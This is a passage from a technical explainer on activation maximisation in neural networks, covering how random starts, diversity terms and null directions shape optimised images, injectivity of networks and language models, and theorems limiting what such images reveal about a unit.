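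The search is deterministic once the starting point is fixed, but the starting point is random, so the search ends at 2 with probability 0.4 and at 7 with probability 0.6. Explicit probability models of optimised images describe distributions of this kind. The probability of reaching a peak depends on the width of its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the search reaches that peak, and not on its height. Raising the height of the lower peak from 5 to 5.9 would leave the probability of ending at 2 unchanged at 40%, but drawing the starting points from between 0 and 5 would raise it to 80%.

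The average outcome is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 5, a point on the slope that no run returns. Averaging several optimised images can likewise produce an image that is not a local maximum. Keeping the best of several runs works better, since five runs include the higher peak 99% of the time. Agreement among runs does not rule out another peak. In this example, nine runs would all end at the same peak about 1% of the time, but if only 5% of starting points led to the second peak, nine runs would miss it 63% of the time.

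Rounding errors can change which peak a run reaches if it starts very close to the valley. Near the bottom of a smooth valley, the gradient is proportional to the distance from the bottom, so each step multiplies that distance by a constant factor. If the factor is 1.01, a distance of one ten-millionth grows to 1 in about 1,620 steps, fewer than the 2,560 in the widely used configuration described earlier. Near a peak, each step shrinks the distance to the peak, so rounding errors mostly disappear unless they push the run into another basin.

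### Flat regions and exact ties

A rectified unit's output and gradient are both zero when its input is negative. Suppose an image is one pixel with brightness b between 0 and 1, and the unit's activation is b − 0.5 if b is above 0.5, and zero otherwise. A search that starts above 0.5 ends at b = 1, but one that starts below 0.5 has no gradient to follow and returns its starting image. With a uniformly random start, half the runs return a white pixel, and the other half return different shades of grey that don't show what activates the unit.

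Maximising the target unit's input before the nonlinearity is applied prevents that unit from blocking the gradient, but units in earlier layers can still block it. Erhan and colleagues defined activation as this input.

Flat regions can also occur at the maximum, where many images share the highest score. The channel score sums activations over all positions, so an image and a shifted copy of it can have exactly the same score. Suppose a layer's units sit 16 pixels apart on a 224 × 224-pixel image that wraps around at the edges. Shifting the image by 16 pixels moves every activation to the next position and leaves the sum unchanged, so a single pattern can have 14 × 14 = 196 equally good versions. In networks that add a border of zeros instead of wrapping around, the scores are only approximately equal.

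A continuous family of images can also tie for the highest score. *Complex cells* in the visual cortex respond to stripes of a particular width and angle wherever the light and dark bands fall. A standard model scores an image I as (g·I)² + (h·I)², where g and h are striped filters that differ by a quarter of a cycle. For stripes at phase φ, the filters' responses are proportional to cos φ and sin φ. Since cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, all phases score the same, and the phase of the optimised image depends on the starting noise.

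Real units are rarely so exact. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), Cadena, Weis and colleagues considered a less regular model of a complex cell, which combines several filters with different preferred phases. Every phase gave more than 80% of the highest activation, but one gave slightly more than the rest. When they searched for six images at once without encouraging variety, four ended at that phase. A small difference in activation can therefore make most runs end at the same phase, even though the unit responds strongly to every phase.

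### Changing the path without moving the peaks

Preconditioning, such as the Fourier parameterisation, rescales or mixes the components of the gradient before each step. This can also change which maximum a run reaches. It doesn't move the maxima, because if no small change to an image raises the score, that remains true in any coordinates that cover the same images. But it makes the search move faster in some directions than before, so the search may enter a different basin.

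For example, if the score is the product uv of two adjustable numbers, each between −3 and 3, it has two equally good maxima, (3, 3) and (−3, −3). At the starting point (2, −1) the gradient is (−1, 2), so u falls and v rises. If both numbers change at the rates given by the gradient, v becomes positive while u is still positive, and the search ends at (3, 3). If preconditioning slows v by a factor of 100, u becomes negative before v becomes positive. v then falls too, and the search ends at (−3, −3).

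In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues describe changing the parameterisation as stretching and shrinking the basins of attraction. Papers that use different parameterisations can therefore show different images for the same unit, each close to a local maximum. The parameterisation may also change the starting images, because random Fourier coefficients scaled to favour low frequencies produce smoother noise than random pixels.

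### What repeated random starts have found

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues ran the earliest test of how much the starting image matters. For each unit, they started from nine random images, drawing each pixel uniformly between 0 and 1, and rescaled the image after every step to the average length of the training images. They kept the most strongly activating of the nine results, and showed the variation for four third-layer units on each of their two datasets. Most of the results agreed, and the maximum activations were similar. In the introduction to their report, they make the stronger claim that all the starts they tested led consistently to the maximum.

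The activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the image, so you would expect it to have several peaks. The researchers wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or the activations of units in these networks tend to have a single peak. However, they judged the similarity of the resulting images by eye, and nine starts can easily miss a peak with a narrow basin. When the runs stopped agreeing on 20 × 20 patches, they attributed this to the greater complexity of the larger images. They expected that convolutional networks might still give good pictures for large inputs.

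In 2026, Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared images across five fixed seeds for features of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps. For each feature, they produced separate images for up to three denoising steps, choosing those at which the feature was most often among the most active. One sparse-autoencoder feature gave diagonal strokes at every chosen step, and the feature for human figures was consistent across seeds at two of its three steps. One raw channel gave butterfly-like shapes at one step and noise that differed between seeds at the other two.

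However, they began each search from an image that the diffusion model had generated while they artificially increased the target feature, so different seeds did not give independent random starts. Calibration runs that started from random noise produced only high-frequency noise, for both raw channels and autoencoder features. Some of the agreement between seeds could therefore come from the starting images, although these often looked uniform and uninformative for the features shown in detail. Agreement across objectives was also a warning sign. A house-like structure in one starting image seemed meaningful until the same pattern appeared for unrelated channels under the same seed.

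### Multifaceted units

Starting from random noise is a poor way to find out whether a unit responds to several kinds of image, since most starts may fall in one large basin. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) made starting images from photographs instead. For each class of the classifier CaffeNet, they recorded a late layer's activations for the roughly 1,300 training images and reduced these activations to two dimensions. They then divided the images into ten clusters, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and started one search from each average.

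A unit is *multifaceted* if it responds to several visually different kinds of image. The unit for "grocery store" produced separate pictures of rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and the front of a shop. The unit for "bell pepper" produced peppers of different colours, alone and in groups. Facets were not noticeable in the first two layers. From the third layer on, they differed increasingly, first in details such as colour and rotation and, in later layers, in the kind of object.

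They also tested whether starting from an image between two facets would produce a mixture. They blended two photographs from different clusters in eight proportions and started a search from each blend. The search usually produced one facet or the other rather than a hybrid, as one would expect if the facets were separate peaks with a valley between them.

Different starting images sometimes led to similar results. Searches that began from a stuffed or cut-open pepper seemed to produce a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that whole peppers may have a larger basin of attraction because they are more common, but also that the network may never have associated the stuffing with the class. For one hidden unit, searches that began from a white photocopier and from a truck both produced a yellow dog.

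The researchers set the number of clusters by hand in this method, so the number of facets is not a finding. The averaged photographs also supply a colour scheme and rough layout, which can persist in the final image. A green background in one image and a blue one in another may therefore reflect the photographs more than the unit.

### Asking for different images

*Feature Visualization* takes a different approach. It optimises several images together and adds a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For image a, let a_i(p) be the activation of channel i at position p in some layer. The Gram matrix of the image has the entries

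G^a_ij = Σ_p a_i(p) a_j(p),

and each entry is large when channels i and j are active in the same places. With the matrices written as long vectors, the diversity term is

C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (G^a·G^b) / (‖G^a‖ ‖G^b‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two Gram matrices, so the term is lowest when all the images have the same combinations of active channels. The sum over p discards position, so shifting an image hardly changes its Gram matrix. The search therefore has to vary textures and parts to raise the term.

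In the 2017 article, Olah and colleagues show that the extra images can correct a wrong interpretation. A plain search for one unit of GoogLeNet produced an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Images for another unit showed cats, foxes and cars, which suggests it responds to several unrelated things.

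The term can also create differences that have nothing to do with the unit. Take a score with a single peak, −x², and search for two numbers that maximise

−x₁² − x₂² + λ|x₁ − x₂|.

The solution is x₁ = λ/2 and x₂ = −λ/2, or the reverse. For any positive λ, the search returns two different answers, although only one input maximises the unit's activation. In real images, Olah and colleagues saw unrelated details such as eyes appear when the optimisation pushed the images to differ. The variety could also be unnatural. For a unit that responds to balls, the images did not clearly separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls.

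Cadena and colleagues limited this problem by checking how much activation the extra variety cost. They optimised a batch of images I₁, …, Iₙ to maximise

Σ_i y(I_i) + α Σ_i log P(I_i) + λ min_{i≠j} d(I_i, I_j),

where y is the activation of one unit, P is the probability of the image under a model of natural images, and d is the distance between two images' activations in the preceding layer. They used the smallest distance between any two images because the average distance can be high when the images form two tight groups. For the complex cell, placing half the images at one phase and half at the opposite phase maximises the average distance, but it shows only two of the possible phases.

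They tried values of λ from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling it each time, and kept the largest value at which the average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum. In one layer of the classifier VGG-19, adding the diversity term to the search made the smallest distance between images 2 to 100 times larger. The increases were much smaller in a network with the same architecture but random weights, so most of the tolerance for different images came from training. The largest increases may partly reflect images that were nearly identical without the diversity term, since dividing by a very small distance gives a large ratio. Because the 90% threshold applies to the average, a set of six images could pass with five at 100% and one at just over 40%.

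Some units in VGG-19 responded to a texture, such as a dark grid, almost regardless of where its lines fell. Others needed a shape in a particular place but tolerated changes in its size and colour. To measure the difference, Cadena and colleagues optimised an image twice as wide as the area a unit responds to, so that crops from anywhere in it would activate the unit. The crops activated texture units nearly as strongly as the separate images did, but activated shape units substantially less. ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs, had hardly any texture units in the layers they examined.

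They could measure a unit's sensitivity to shifts only because they targeted it at a single position. The channel score is highest for images that activate the channel at every position, so its results look insensitive to shifts even if the individual units are sensitive to them. For one unit that responded to a circle with rays, the larger image looked like a field of edges, without the circle.

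### Whether the variation is a defect

If the goal is to find the image with the highest activation, a run that ends at a lower peak has failed, and it makes sense to keep only the best of many runs. But this discards useful information about what the unit responds to, such as the image in the two-peak example that reaches 83% of the highest score.

Comparing activations helps distinguish these cases. If different images activate the unit almost equally, the unit probably tolerates the differences between them. If the activations vary widely, as they did in the repeated text searches for one language-model neuron, many of the runs got stuck. A high activation does not establish a facet, because noise can also activate a unit strongly. A facet is more credible if photographs of the same kind also activate the unit, and less credible if the same pattern appears for unrelated units under the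 same seed.

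## When different objectives lead to the same image

For a given network and set of permitted images, two objectives lead to the same image whenever they rank the images in the same order. The simplest example is a change of scale. For any positive number c,

(cx)·y(I) = c (x·y(I)),

so doubling all the weights doubles every score and leaves the best image unchanged. This is why objectives have length one: the convention keeps a single representative of all the positive multiples of x. A negative c reverses the ranking, so x and −x normally lead to different images.

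### Null directions

Two objectives of length one can still be equivalent if some combination of units has the same value for every image. Such a combination is a null direction. If n·y(I) = κ for every permitted image I, then

(x + cn)·y(I) = x·y(I) + cκ.

Every image's score changes by the same amount, so x and x + cn have the same maximisers.

We can write the same condition in terms of gradients. The Jacobian, Dy, is a table with one row per unit and one column per adjustable number of the image. Each entry is the rate at which that unit's activation changes with that number. The gradient of the score x·y is x·Dy, the sum of the rows weighted by x. If n·y never changes, then n·Dy = 0 at every image. Conversely, if n·Dy = 0 at every image, then n·y stays the same along any path between images, so it is constant if every pair of images is connected by a path.

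The objectives x and x + cn therefore have the same gradient everywhere. If a search for each starts from the same image and uses the same random draws, both take the same path. If the draws are random, the results have the same distribution under both objectives. Reinbold and Westermann therefore aim to recover an objective only up to a shift along the null directions, followed by rescaling to length one.

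The condition must hold at every image, because any objective has zero gradient at its own interior maximum. Reinbold and Westermann therefore estimate the null directions by comparing Jacobians at many optimised images.

Two objectives can be almost 180° apart and still lead to the same image. Let x and n be perpendicular unit vectors, where all images score the same on n. The objective cos θ x + sin θ n is also a unit vector, and it leads to the same image for every angle θ between −90° and 90°. At exactly 90° the objective is n itself, so the search never leaves its starting noise.

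This equivalence is exact only for the score without a penalty. If the search subtracts a penalty R(I), the objective cos θ x + sin θ n multiplies x·y by cos θ but leaves the penalty unchanged. At 60°, this has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so the image may be smoother.

A cosine factor can also break the equivalence. Suppose one unit outputs b, which the search can set anywhere from 0 to 3, and another always outputs 1. Under the plain score, the objectives (1, 0) and (1, 3) both peak at b = 3. If the search multiplies the score by the squared cosine of the angle between the objective and the feature response, (1, 0) still peaks at b = 3, but (1, 3) peaks at about b = 0.55, much closer to b = 1/3, where the response (b, 1) points in the same direction as the objective. Adding a null direction whose constant value κ is zero does not move the peak, because it leaves x·y unchanged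 for every image.

### Dead units and redundant scores

A rectified unit is dead if its input is negative for every permitted image, so it always outputs zero. Its row of the Jacobian is then zero everywhere, and any weight the objective puts on it has no effect on the image. If the second of two units is dead, the objective (0.6, 0.8) reduces to 0.6y₁ and leads to the same image as (1, 0), although most of its weight is on the dead unit. A unit that outputs zero for the starting image is not dead if other permitted images can activate it.

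Any exact linear relation among the units also gives a null direction. For example, if one unit duplicates another, their difference is always zero. Final layers can have many such relations. Suppose a classifier computes 1,000 logits, each a weighted sum of the same 512 activations plus a constant. The 1,000 weight vectors lie in a 512-dimensional space, so at least 488 independent combinations of them equal zero, and each gives a null direction of the logits. The 1,000 single-class objectives may still lead to different images, but much of the detail in a general mixture of classes cannot be recovered from the image.

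The case of two classes is easy to work through. Suppose the two logits always sum to zero, so that y₂(I) = −y₁(I). The objective (a, b) then scores (a − b)y₁(I), which gives:

| Aim | Objective | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the first logit | (1, 0) | y₁ |
| Lower the second logit | (0, −1) | −y₂ = y₁ |
| Raise their difference | (1, −1)/√2 | √2 y₁ |

All three scores are positive multiples of y₁, so these are the same objective. The null direction is (1, 1)/√2.

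Logits often have a nearly constant sum because of the softmax. Adding the same number s to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

exp(lₖ + s) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ + s) = eˢ exp(lₖ) / (eˢ Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)) = pₖ.

The usual training loss depends only on these probabilities, so the training data do not determine the sum of the logits. The sum could still vary from image to image, so this alone does not give a null direction. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared weights, makes the sum constant. The logit for class k is lₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ, where h is the list of activations in the preceding layer. With K classes, subtracting the average weight vector w̄ from every wₖ leaves the probabilities unchanged and lowers the sum of squared weights by K‖w̄‖². The penalty is therefore smallest when the weight vectors sum to zero, and the logits then add up to Σbₖ for every image.

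Gradient descent also moves the weights towards this solution. For one training image, the gradient of the loss with respect to wₖ is (pₖ − tₖ)h, where tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both pₖ and tₖ sum to one over the classes, so these gradients sum to zero and the data never change the sum of the weight vectors. Weight decay shrinks that sum a little at every step. Reinbold and Westermann found approximately the direction (1, …, 1) in a ten-class network and suspected an explanation of this kind. They trained the network by gradient descent with weight decay, so the derivation applies.

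If the search maximises probabilities instead of logits, (1, …, 1) is an exact null direction in every classifier, because probabilities always sum to one.

*A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach* describes another equivalent form of the softmax model, which subtracts the last class's coefficients from those of every class. The model assigns the same probabilities as before, but the last logit is always zero, so the null direction is (0, …, 0, 1) instead of (1, …, 1). Maximising the logit of class 1 means maximising l₁ in the original model but l₁ − l_K in this one. With three or more classes, two classifiers that assign the same probabilities to every image can therefore produce different optimised images for the same class.

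### Averaging away a filter

Reducing a channel to one number can create null directions that its separate positions do not have. For example, an edge-detecting filter might run along a row of 100 pixels with values between 0 and 1 and output the step from each pixel to the next, I(p+1) − I(p). In the sum of these outputs, every pixel except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so the total is I(100) − I(1). Maximising this total makes the last pixel white and the first one black, and leaves the rest of the row as noise.

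A wider filter, I(p+2) − I(p), has much the same fate. Its total depends only on the first two and the last two pixels. The table gives the totals of both filters for three rows, with and without setting negative outputs to zero before adding:

| Row of pixels | Narrow, plain | Wide, plain | Narrow, rectified | Wide, rectified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, … | 1 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
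| Dark left half, bright right half | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Without rectification, the highest possible totals are 1 and 2, and any row that is best for the wide filter is also best for the narrow one. With rectification, a downward step no longer subtracts what an upward step added, so the best rows are fine stripes for the narrow filter and stripes twice as wide for the wide one. The optimised image then shows what each filter detects.

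The same thing happens in two dimensions. Every pixel away from the border is multiplied by each of the filter's weights once, so the total output is roughly the sum of the weights times the sum of the pixels. The weights of a Sobel filter, a standard 3 × 3 edge detector, sum to zero, so only the border contributes to its total. Reinbold and Westermann conclude that under plain averaging any filter degenerates into a detector of colour patches plus some border pattern. For 64 filters applied directly to a colour image, the averages depend almost entirely on the mean red, green and blue, leaving at least 61 approximate null directions. In deeper layers, averaging discards only the spatial pattern of the last linear step, because the earlier layers have already applied nonlinear functions.

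To avoid this cancellation, Reinbold and Westermann take local maxima before averaging. They note that a plain average may be enough if the activations already come from a rectifier or a max-pooling layer. Using a single position also avoids the cancellation, but the image then depends on how large an area that position responds to, which makes layers and networks hard to compare. Maximising a unit's input before the nonlinearity, the remedy described earlier for silent units, works badly with a whole-channel average because of the same cancellation.

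Signal processing has a general version of this argument. A wavelet is a small oscillating filter whose average output over an image is zero. According to *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012), the average remains zero after any further linear step that treats all positions alike, so a useful average needs a nonlinear step first, such as taking absolute values. Averaging still gives shifted copies of an image the same score, but it doesn't by itself make two objectives equivalent.

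### Shared maxima without a null direction

The score depends on an image only through its feature response, so two objectives share a best image exactly when they share a best feature response. With two units, the response to each permitted image is a point in the plane, and the best response for an objective is the point farthest in that objective's direction.

If the points fill a disc, every direction has its own farthest point, so no two objectives lead to the same image. If they lie on a line segment, each end is farthest for half of all directions, and the null direction is perpendicular to the segment. If they fill a square, as in the network discussed at the start that copies two pixels, there is no null direction, but each corner is farthest for a quarter of all directions.

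Rectified units also produce corners. If an objective has only negative weights, any image that sets all its weighted units to zero maximises it. An image that sets the whole layer to zero therefore maximises every such objective. Reinbold and Westermann drew only non-negative weights in their tests, which avoids this case.

Unlike a null direction, a corner makes only the final images the same. The two objectives still have different gradients before the search reaches the corner, so stopping early may produce different images.

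### When the network itself is injective

A network is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) studies this property in networks of rectified units, mainly for image generators, where it means that each generated image comes from only one code. A layer that computes ReLU(Wv) for an input v of n numbers is injective if and only if, for every v, the rows of W whose product with v is zero or positive span the whole n-dimensional space. The other rows output zero, so they don't help determine the exact input.

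Such a layer needs at least 2n outputs. For a typical v, each row has a positive product with exactly one of v and −v, and each of these two inputs needs n such rows. 2n outputs are enough if the weights are chosen well, for example by including each row together with its negative. With random Gaussian weights, the probability that the layer is injective tends to one as n grows if there are at least 10.5n outputs, and to zero if there are at most 3.3n.

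A deep network is injective if all its layers are, but it can also be injective when some are not. Puthawala and colleagues also proved that injective networks can approximate any continuous function from n numbers to at least 2n + 1 numbers, to any accuracy on a bounded region. These guarantees do not cover the feature response of an image classifier, which has far fewer numbers than the image and can at best be injective on a restricted set of images.

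Language models have discrete inputs, which changes the problem. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely give different internal states at the last token. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the standard design for models that generate text, under these assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
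- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that includes the GELU activation function but not the rectifier.
- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of finitely many gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' states as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the two states differ, so randomly drawn weights give both prompts the same state with probability zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that make any pair collide also form a set of measure zero. A gradient step cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero, so the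 result still holds after training. Someone could still create a collision deliberately by giving two tokens the same embedding.

They also compared the states of 100,000 prompts in each of six models, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no collisions. Their reconstruction algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the states of GPT-2 Small, but it uses the states at every position. Efficient recovery from the last state alone remains an open problem.

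*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) showed that for each layer, either no setting of the weights is injective or almost all are. Tests of LLaMA-3 and Qwen models on 100,000 texts found no collisions, even with activations rounded to 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits produced a few. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none with 4-bit weights. The two findings are compatible because rounding the activations directly merges nearby states, whereas rounding the weights only gives a slightly different network.

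Von Strauss also points out that the theory assumes exact real numbers. On an actual computer, a state of 4,096 16-bit numbers has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens, so some long prompts must produce the same state, even if nobody ever finds them.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) calls language models invertible only when inputs are restricted to real text. If a search can use arbitrary inputs, an input that reproduces the model's output may not resemble the original.

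### Why an injective network is not enough

The network that copies two pixels is injective, yet several objectives share each of its corners. Injective networks can also have null directions.

The construction of Puthawala and colleagues gives an example of an injective network whose visualisation map is not injective. Once a layer has enough rows to be injective, it stays injective whatever rows are added. But each added row that duplicates an existing one creates a null direction, and each added row of zeros creates a dead unit.

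Transformers that satisfy the language-model theorem can also have null directions. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the average activation from every unit, so the results sum to zero for every prompt. This makes (1, …, 1) a null direction before the layer rescales its units. After the layer multiplies each unit i by a non-zero factor gᵢ, the null direction has weights proportional to 1/gᵢ.

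For text, the visualisation map would not be injective even without null directions, because there are infinitely many objectives and only finitely many texts of a given length. Objectives that share a best text can also be very different. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^56 texts of 12 tokens. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, the directions within 75° of a given one make up less than one part in 10^75 of all directions. If objectives with the same best text were always less than 75° apart, all the texts together would be best for only a tiny fraction of the objectives. Every objective has a best text, so some text must be best for two objectives at least 75° apart.

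Digital images are also finite in number, but there are about 10^362,508 colour images of 224 × 224 pixels with 256 levels per value. For 512 units, that is enough in principle for even extremely similar objectives to have different images. Whether they do in a particular network depends on its null directions and on the corners in its set of feature responses.

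## What a maximising input can and cannot tell about the unit

People who look at an optimised image usually want to know what the unit does, and in particular how strongly it would respond to other images. They may not be able to work this out from the image alone. As noted at the start, the one-pixel functions b and b² share a best image, but a mid-grey pixel gives 0.5 under b and 0.25 under b². *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2024) works out how bad such disagreements can get when the user doesn't know the unit's function.

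### Predicting a unit from its extremes

Let f(I) be the activation of a unit for the image I, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let every pixel value also lie between 0 and 1. The user sees four things:

Φ(f) = (I_min, I_max, f_min, f_max).

The user has the image with the lowest activation, the image with the highest, and the two activations. The user may also know what class of functions f belongs to, but knows nothing else about f. A *decoder* is any rule, including a person's judgement, that turns this information into a predicted function f̂. Its error is the largest gap between f̂(I) and f(I) over all permitted images I.

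Proposition 1 sets a baseline. There is a decoder that achieves

max |f(I) − f̂(I)| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

for every function f. It ignores both pictures and predicts the midpoint m = (f_min + f_max)/2 for every image. The true activation lies between f_min and f_max, so it is never more than half the range away from m.

According to Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For any decoder and any f in the class, the class contains a function f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

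max |f′(I) − f̂(I)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2.

Geirhos and colleagues prove this for the class of all functions, for neural networks, for networks that fit some data distribution as well as possible, for piecewise affine functions (made of flat or evenly sloping pieces), and for monotonic functions (which either never fall or never rise as pixels get brighter).

Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, in which the decoder only has to tell whether an activation is closer to f_max or to f_min. For any decoder and any f that is not constant, there is again an f′ in the class with the same Φ, and at least one image I for which exactly one of the statements

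f′(I) > m and f̂(I) > m

is true. The decoder then puts that image on the wrong side of the midpoint. This theorem covers the same classes, and convex functions as well.

Neither theorem implies that every unit is unpredictable. A decoder might happen to predict f perfectly, but the user cannot tell from Φ whether the unit is f or f′.

### Two units with the same extremes

One pixel is enough to see why the theorems hold. Let its brightness t run from 0 to 1, and compare

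f(t) = t¹⁰ and f′(t) = 1 − (1 − t)¹⁰.

Both functions rise from 0 for a black pixel to 1 for a white one, so Φ is the same for both. At mid-grey (t = 0.5), however, the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999, so any prediction a decoder makes for this pixel is wrong by at least 0.499 for one of the two units. The functions also differ at other greys, with an average gap of 9/11, or about 0.82, over the whole range.

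The two units also differ in how selective they are. The first exceeds half its maximum only when the pixel is brighter than 0.93, so it detects near-white. The second exceeds half its maximum whenever the pixel is brighter than 0.07, so it detects almost anything that isn't black. The optimised image is the same white pixel for both, so it contains no information about how selective the unit is.

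The general proof uses two simpler functions. Suppose the lowest activation is at a and the highest at b, with a < b. The function f₁ stays at f_min until halfway between a and b, then rises linearly to f_max at b. The function f₂ rises linearly from f_min at a to f_max at the halfway point, then stays there. At the halfway point the two functions differ by the full range, so any single prediction must be off by at least half the range for one of them, and must be on the wrong side of m for one of them. The flat parts mean that these functions also reach their extremes at points other than a and b, but the argument doesn't depend on this, because the power functions have unique extremes.

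Both f₁ and f₂ are monotonic and piecewise affine. A large enough network of rectified units can represent any such function exactly, so the theorem also covers neural networks. For trained networks, Geirhos and colleagues construct data by drawing t at random and labelling it 1 with probability f₁(t) and 0 otherwise. The best possible predictor of the label is then f₁, or f₂ if the labels are drawn using f₂ instead. Knowing that training succeeded therefore does not help a user who knows nothing about the training data.

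### What the user would have to know

| Known about the unit's function | Can the user predict its value, exactly or approximately? | Can the user predict which extreme is nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that fits some data as well as possible | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| Piecewise affine | No | No |
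| Monotonic | No | No |
| Convex | No | No |
| Affine, two or more pixels | No | No |
| Affine, one pixel | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that, with some exceptions, such as constant functions, every function in the class shares its extremes with another function on which the decoder fails. "Yes" means that the user can predict every function in the class at every image. An affine function of one pixel has the form at + b, which is a straight line, so two points determine it. For a constant function, f_min and f_max are equal.

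Even an affine function of two pixels, p and q, cannot always be determined from the inputs that minimise and maximise it. The functions 0.9p + 0.1q and 0.1p + 0.9q are both lowest when both pixels are black and highest when both are white, but if only p is white, the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

This failure comes partly from the limits on the pixel values. If the search instead fixes the length of the image vector at 1, an affine unit w·I + b has its maximum at w/‖w‖ and its minimum at −w/‖w‖, with activations b + ‖w‖ and b − ‖w‖. The maximising image gives the direction of w, half the difference between the activations gives its length, and their average gives b. The user can recover the whole function this way, however many pixels there are. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularising the search could make affine functions recoverable in a similar way.

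A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For these functions, the error is proven to be at least a quarter of the range, instead of a half. This weaker bound leaves open whether convexity helps, but an example shows that it hardly does. Both t and t¹⁰⁰ are convex and have the same extremes, but at t = 0.9 they give 0.9 and about 0.00003, so a decoder must miss one of them by almost 0.45. Higher powers bring the worst-case error as close to half the range as one likes.

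A limit L on the rate of change is more useful. Suppose the activation is 0 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 1. If L = 1, the activation must equal t. If L = 1.5, the activation must be below 0.5 when t is under 1/3 and above 0.5 when t is over 2/3, so only the pixels in between remain uncertain. If L = 2, a mid-grey pixel could have any activation from 0 to 1. The limit for an ordinary image classifier is large, as adversarial examples show.

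### What the theorems leave open

These theorems assume a user who does not have the network. Anyone who runs activation maximisation has it, because the search needs gradients, and can compute the unit's activation for any image. The theorems therefore limit what a user can learn from the pictures alone, but not what a researcher with the network can find out. They also do not rule out recovering an objective from its image, because the network is known in that task.

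They are also worst-case results over every possible grid of pixel values, and almost all such grids look like noise. A user who wants to know how a unit treats photographs may not care that the prediction fails on some such grid. Training might also rarely produce the functions for which the prediction fails. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions, which training could easily learn, but they leave open how often it does.

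People do better than chance when they use optimised images to predict which photographs activate a unit strongly. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with their theorems, because a decoder can suit some functions in a class as long as it fails on others. They add that an observer who does better than chance on one function would have to do worse than chance on another. This matters in practice only if trained networks contain units on which the observer does worse than chance, which the theorems cannot establish.

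In practice, users often also look at the photographs that activate a unit most, or at a set of optimised images chosen to differ from one another. The theorems extend to these cases, since two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ sharply close by. More evidence does exclude some functions. For example, the activation at t = 0.5 distinguishes the two power functions. With a known limit of L = 2, the activations at eleven evenly spaced values of t determine the whole function to within 0.1. The same guarantee for colour images of 224 × 224 pixels would require 11^150,528 images, so for real networks a user has to settle for evidence about typical photographs.

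Geirhos and colleagues call feature visualisations a useful tool for analysing hidden representations. They recommend using them to explore what a unit might do rather than to confirm it, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset samples. For stronger guarantees, they suggest either building networks with a simpler structure or moving away from activation maximisation altogether.

### How networks process optimised images

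Someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations no longer match its behaviour on natural images, while its classifications of those images hardly change. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this, then looked for a similar mismatch in an unaltered network, Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). They reasoned that a good visualisation of the class "cat" should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

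They chose ten classes at random and produced ten optimised images for each class's output unit. They used output units because the class each one responds to is known. For each of 138 layers and sub-layers, they compared the activations that two images produce, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if the activations have the same order from smallest to largest, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They averaged the correlation over pairs of photographs from the same class (s_same), pairs of photographs from different classes (s_diff), and pairs of a photograph and an optimised image for the same class (s_vis). The reported score is

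(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff),

so 1 means that an optimised image is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to one another, and 0 means that it is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are. They had to sample the pairs, because they estimated that the full comparison would take about 1,800 years.

The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Other correlation measures gave the same result. In many early and middle layers, an optimised image for "cat" therefore resembled a photograph of a cat no more than a photograph of a pizza did. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

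A reviewer asked whether this happened because optimised images are unlike the training data. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs as the baseline. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as the training data, but standard classifiers are roughly 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains none of the training classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these sets were still far more similar to one another than optimised images were to training-class photographs. An ordinary change of dataset does not explain the result, although optimised images may be much further from the training data than either set.

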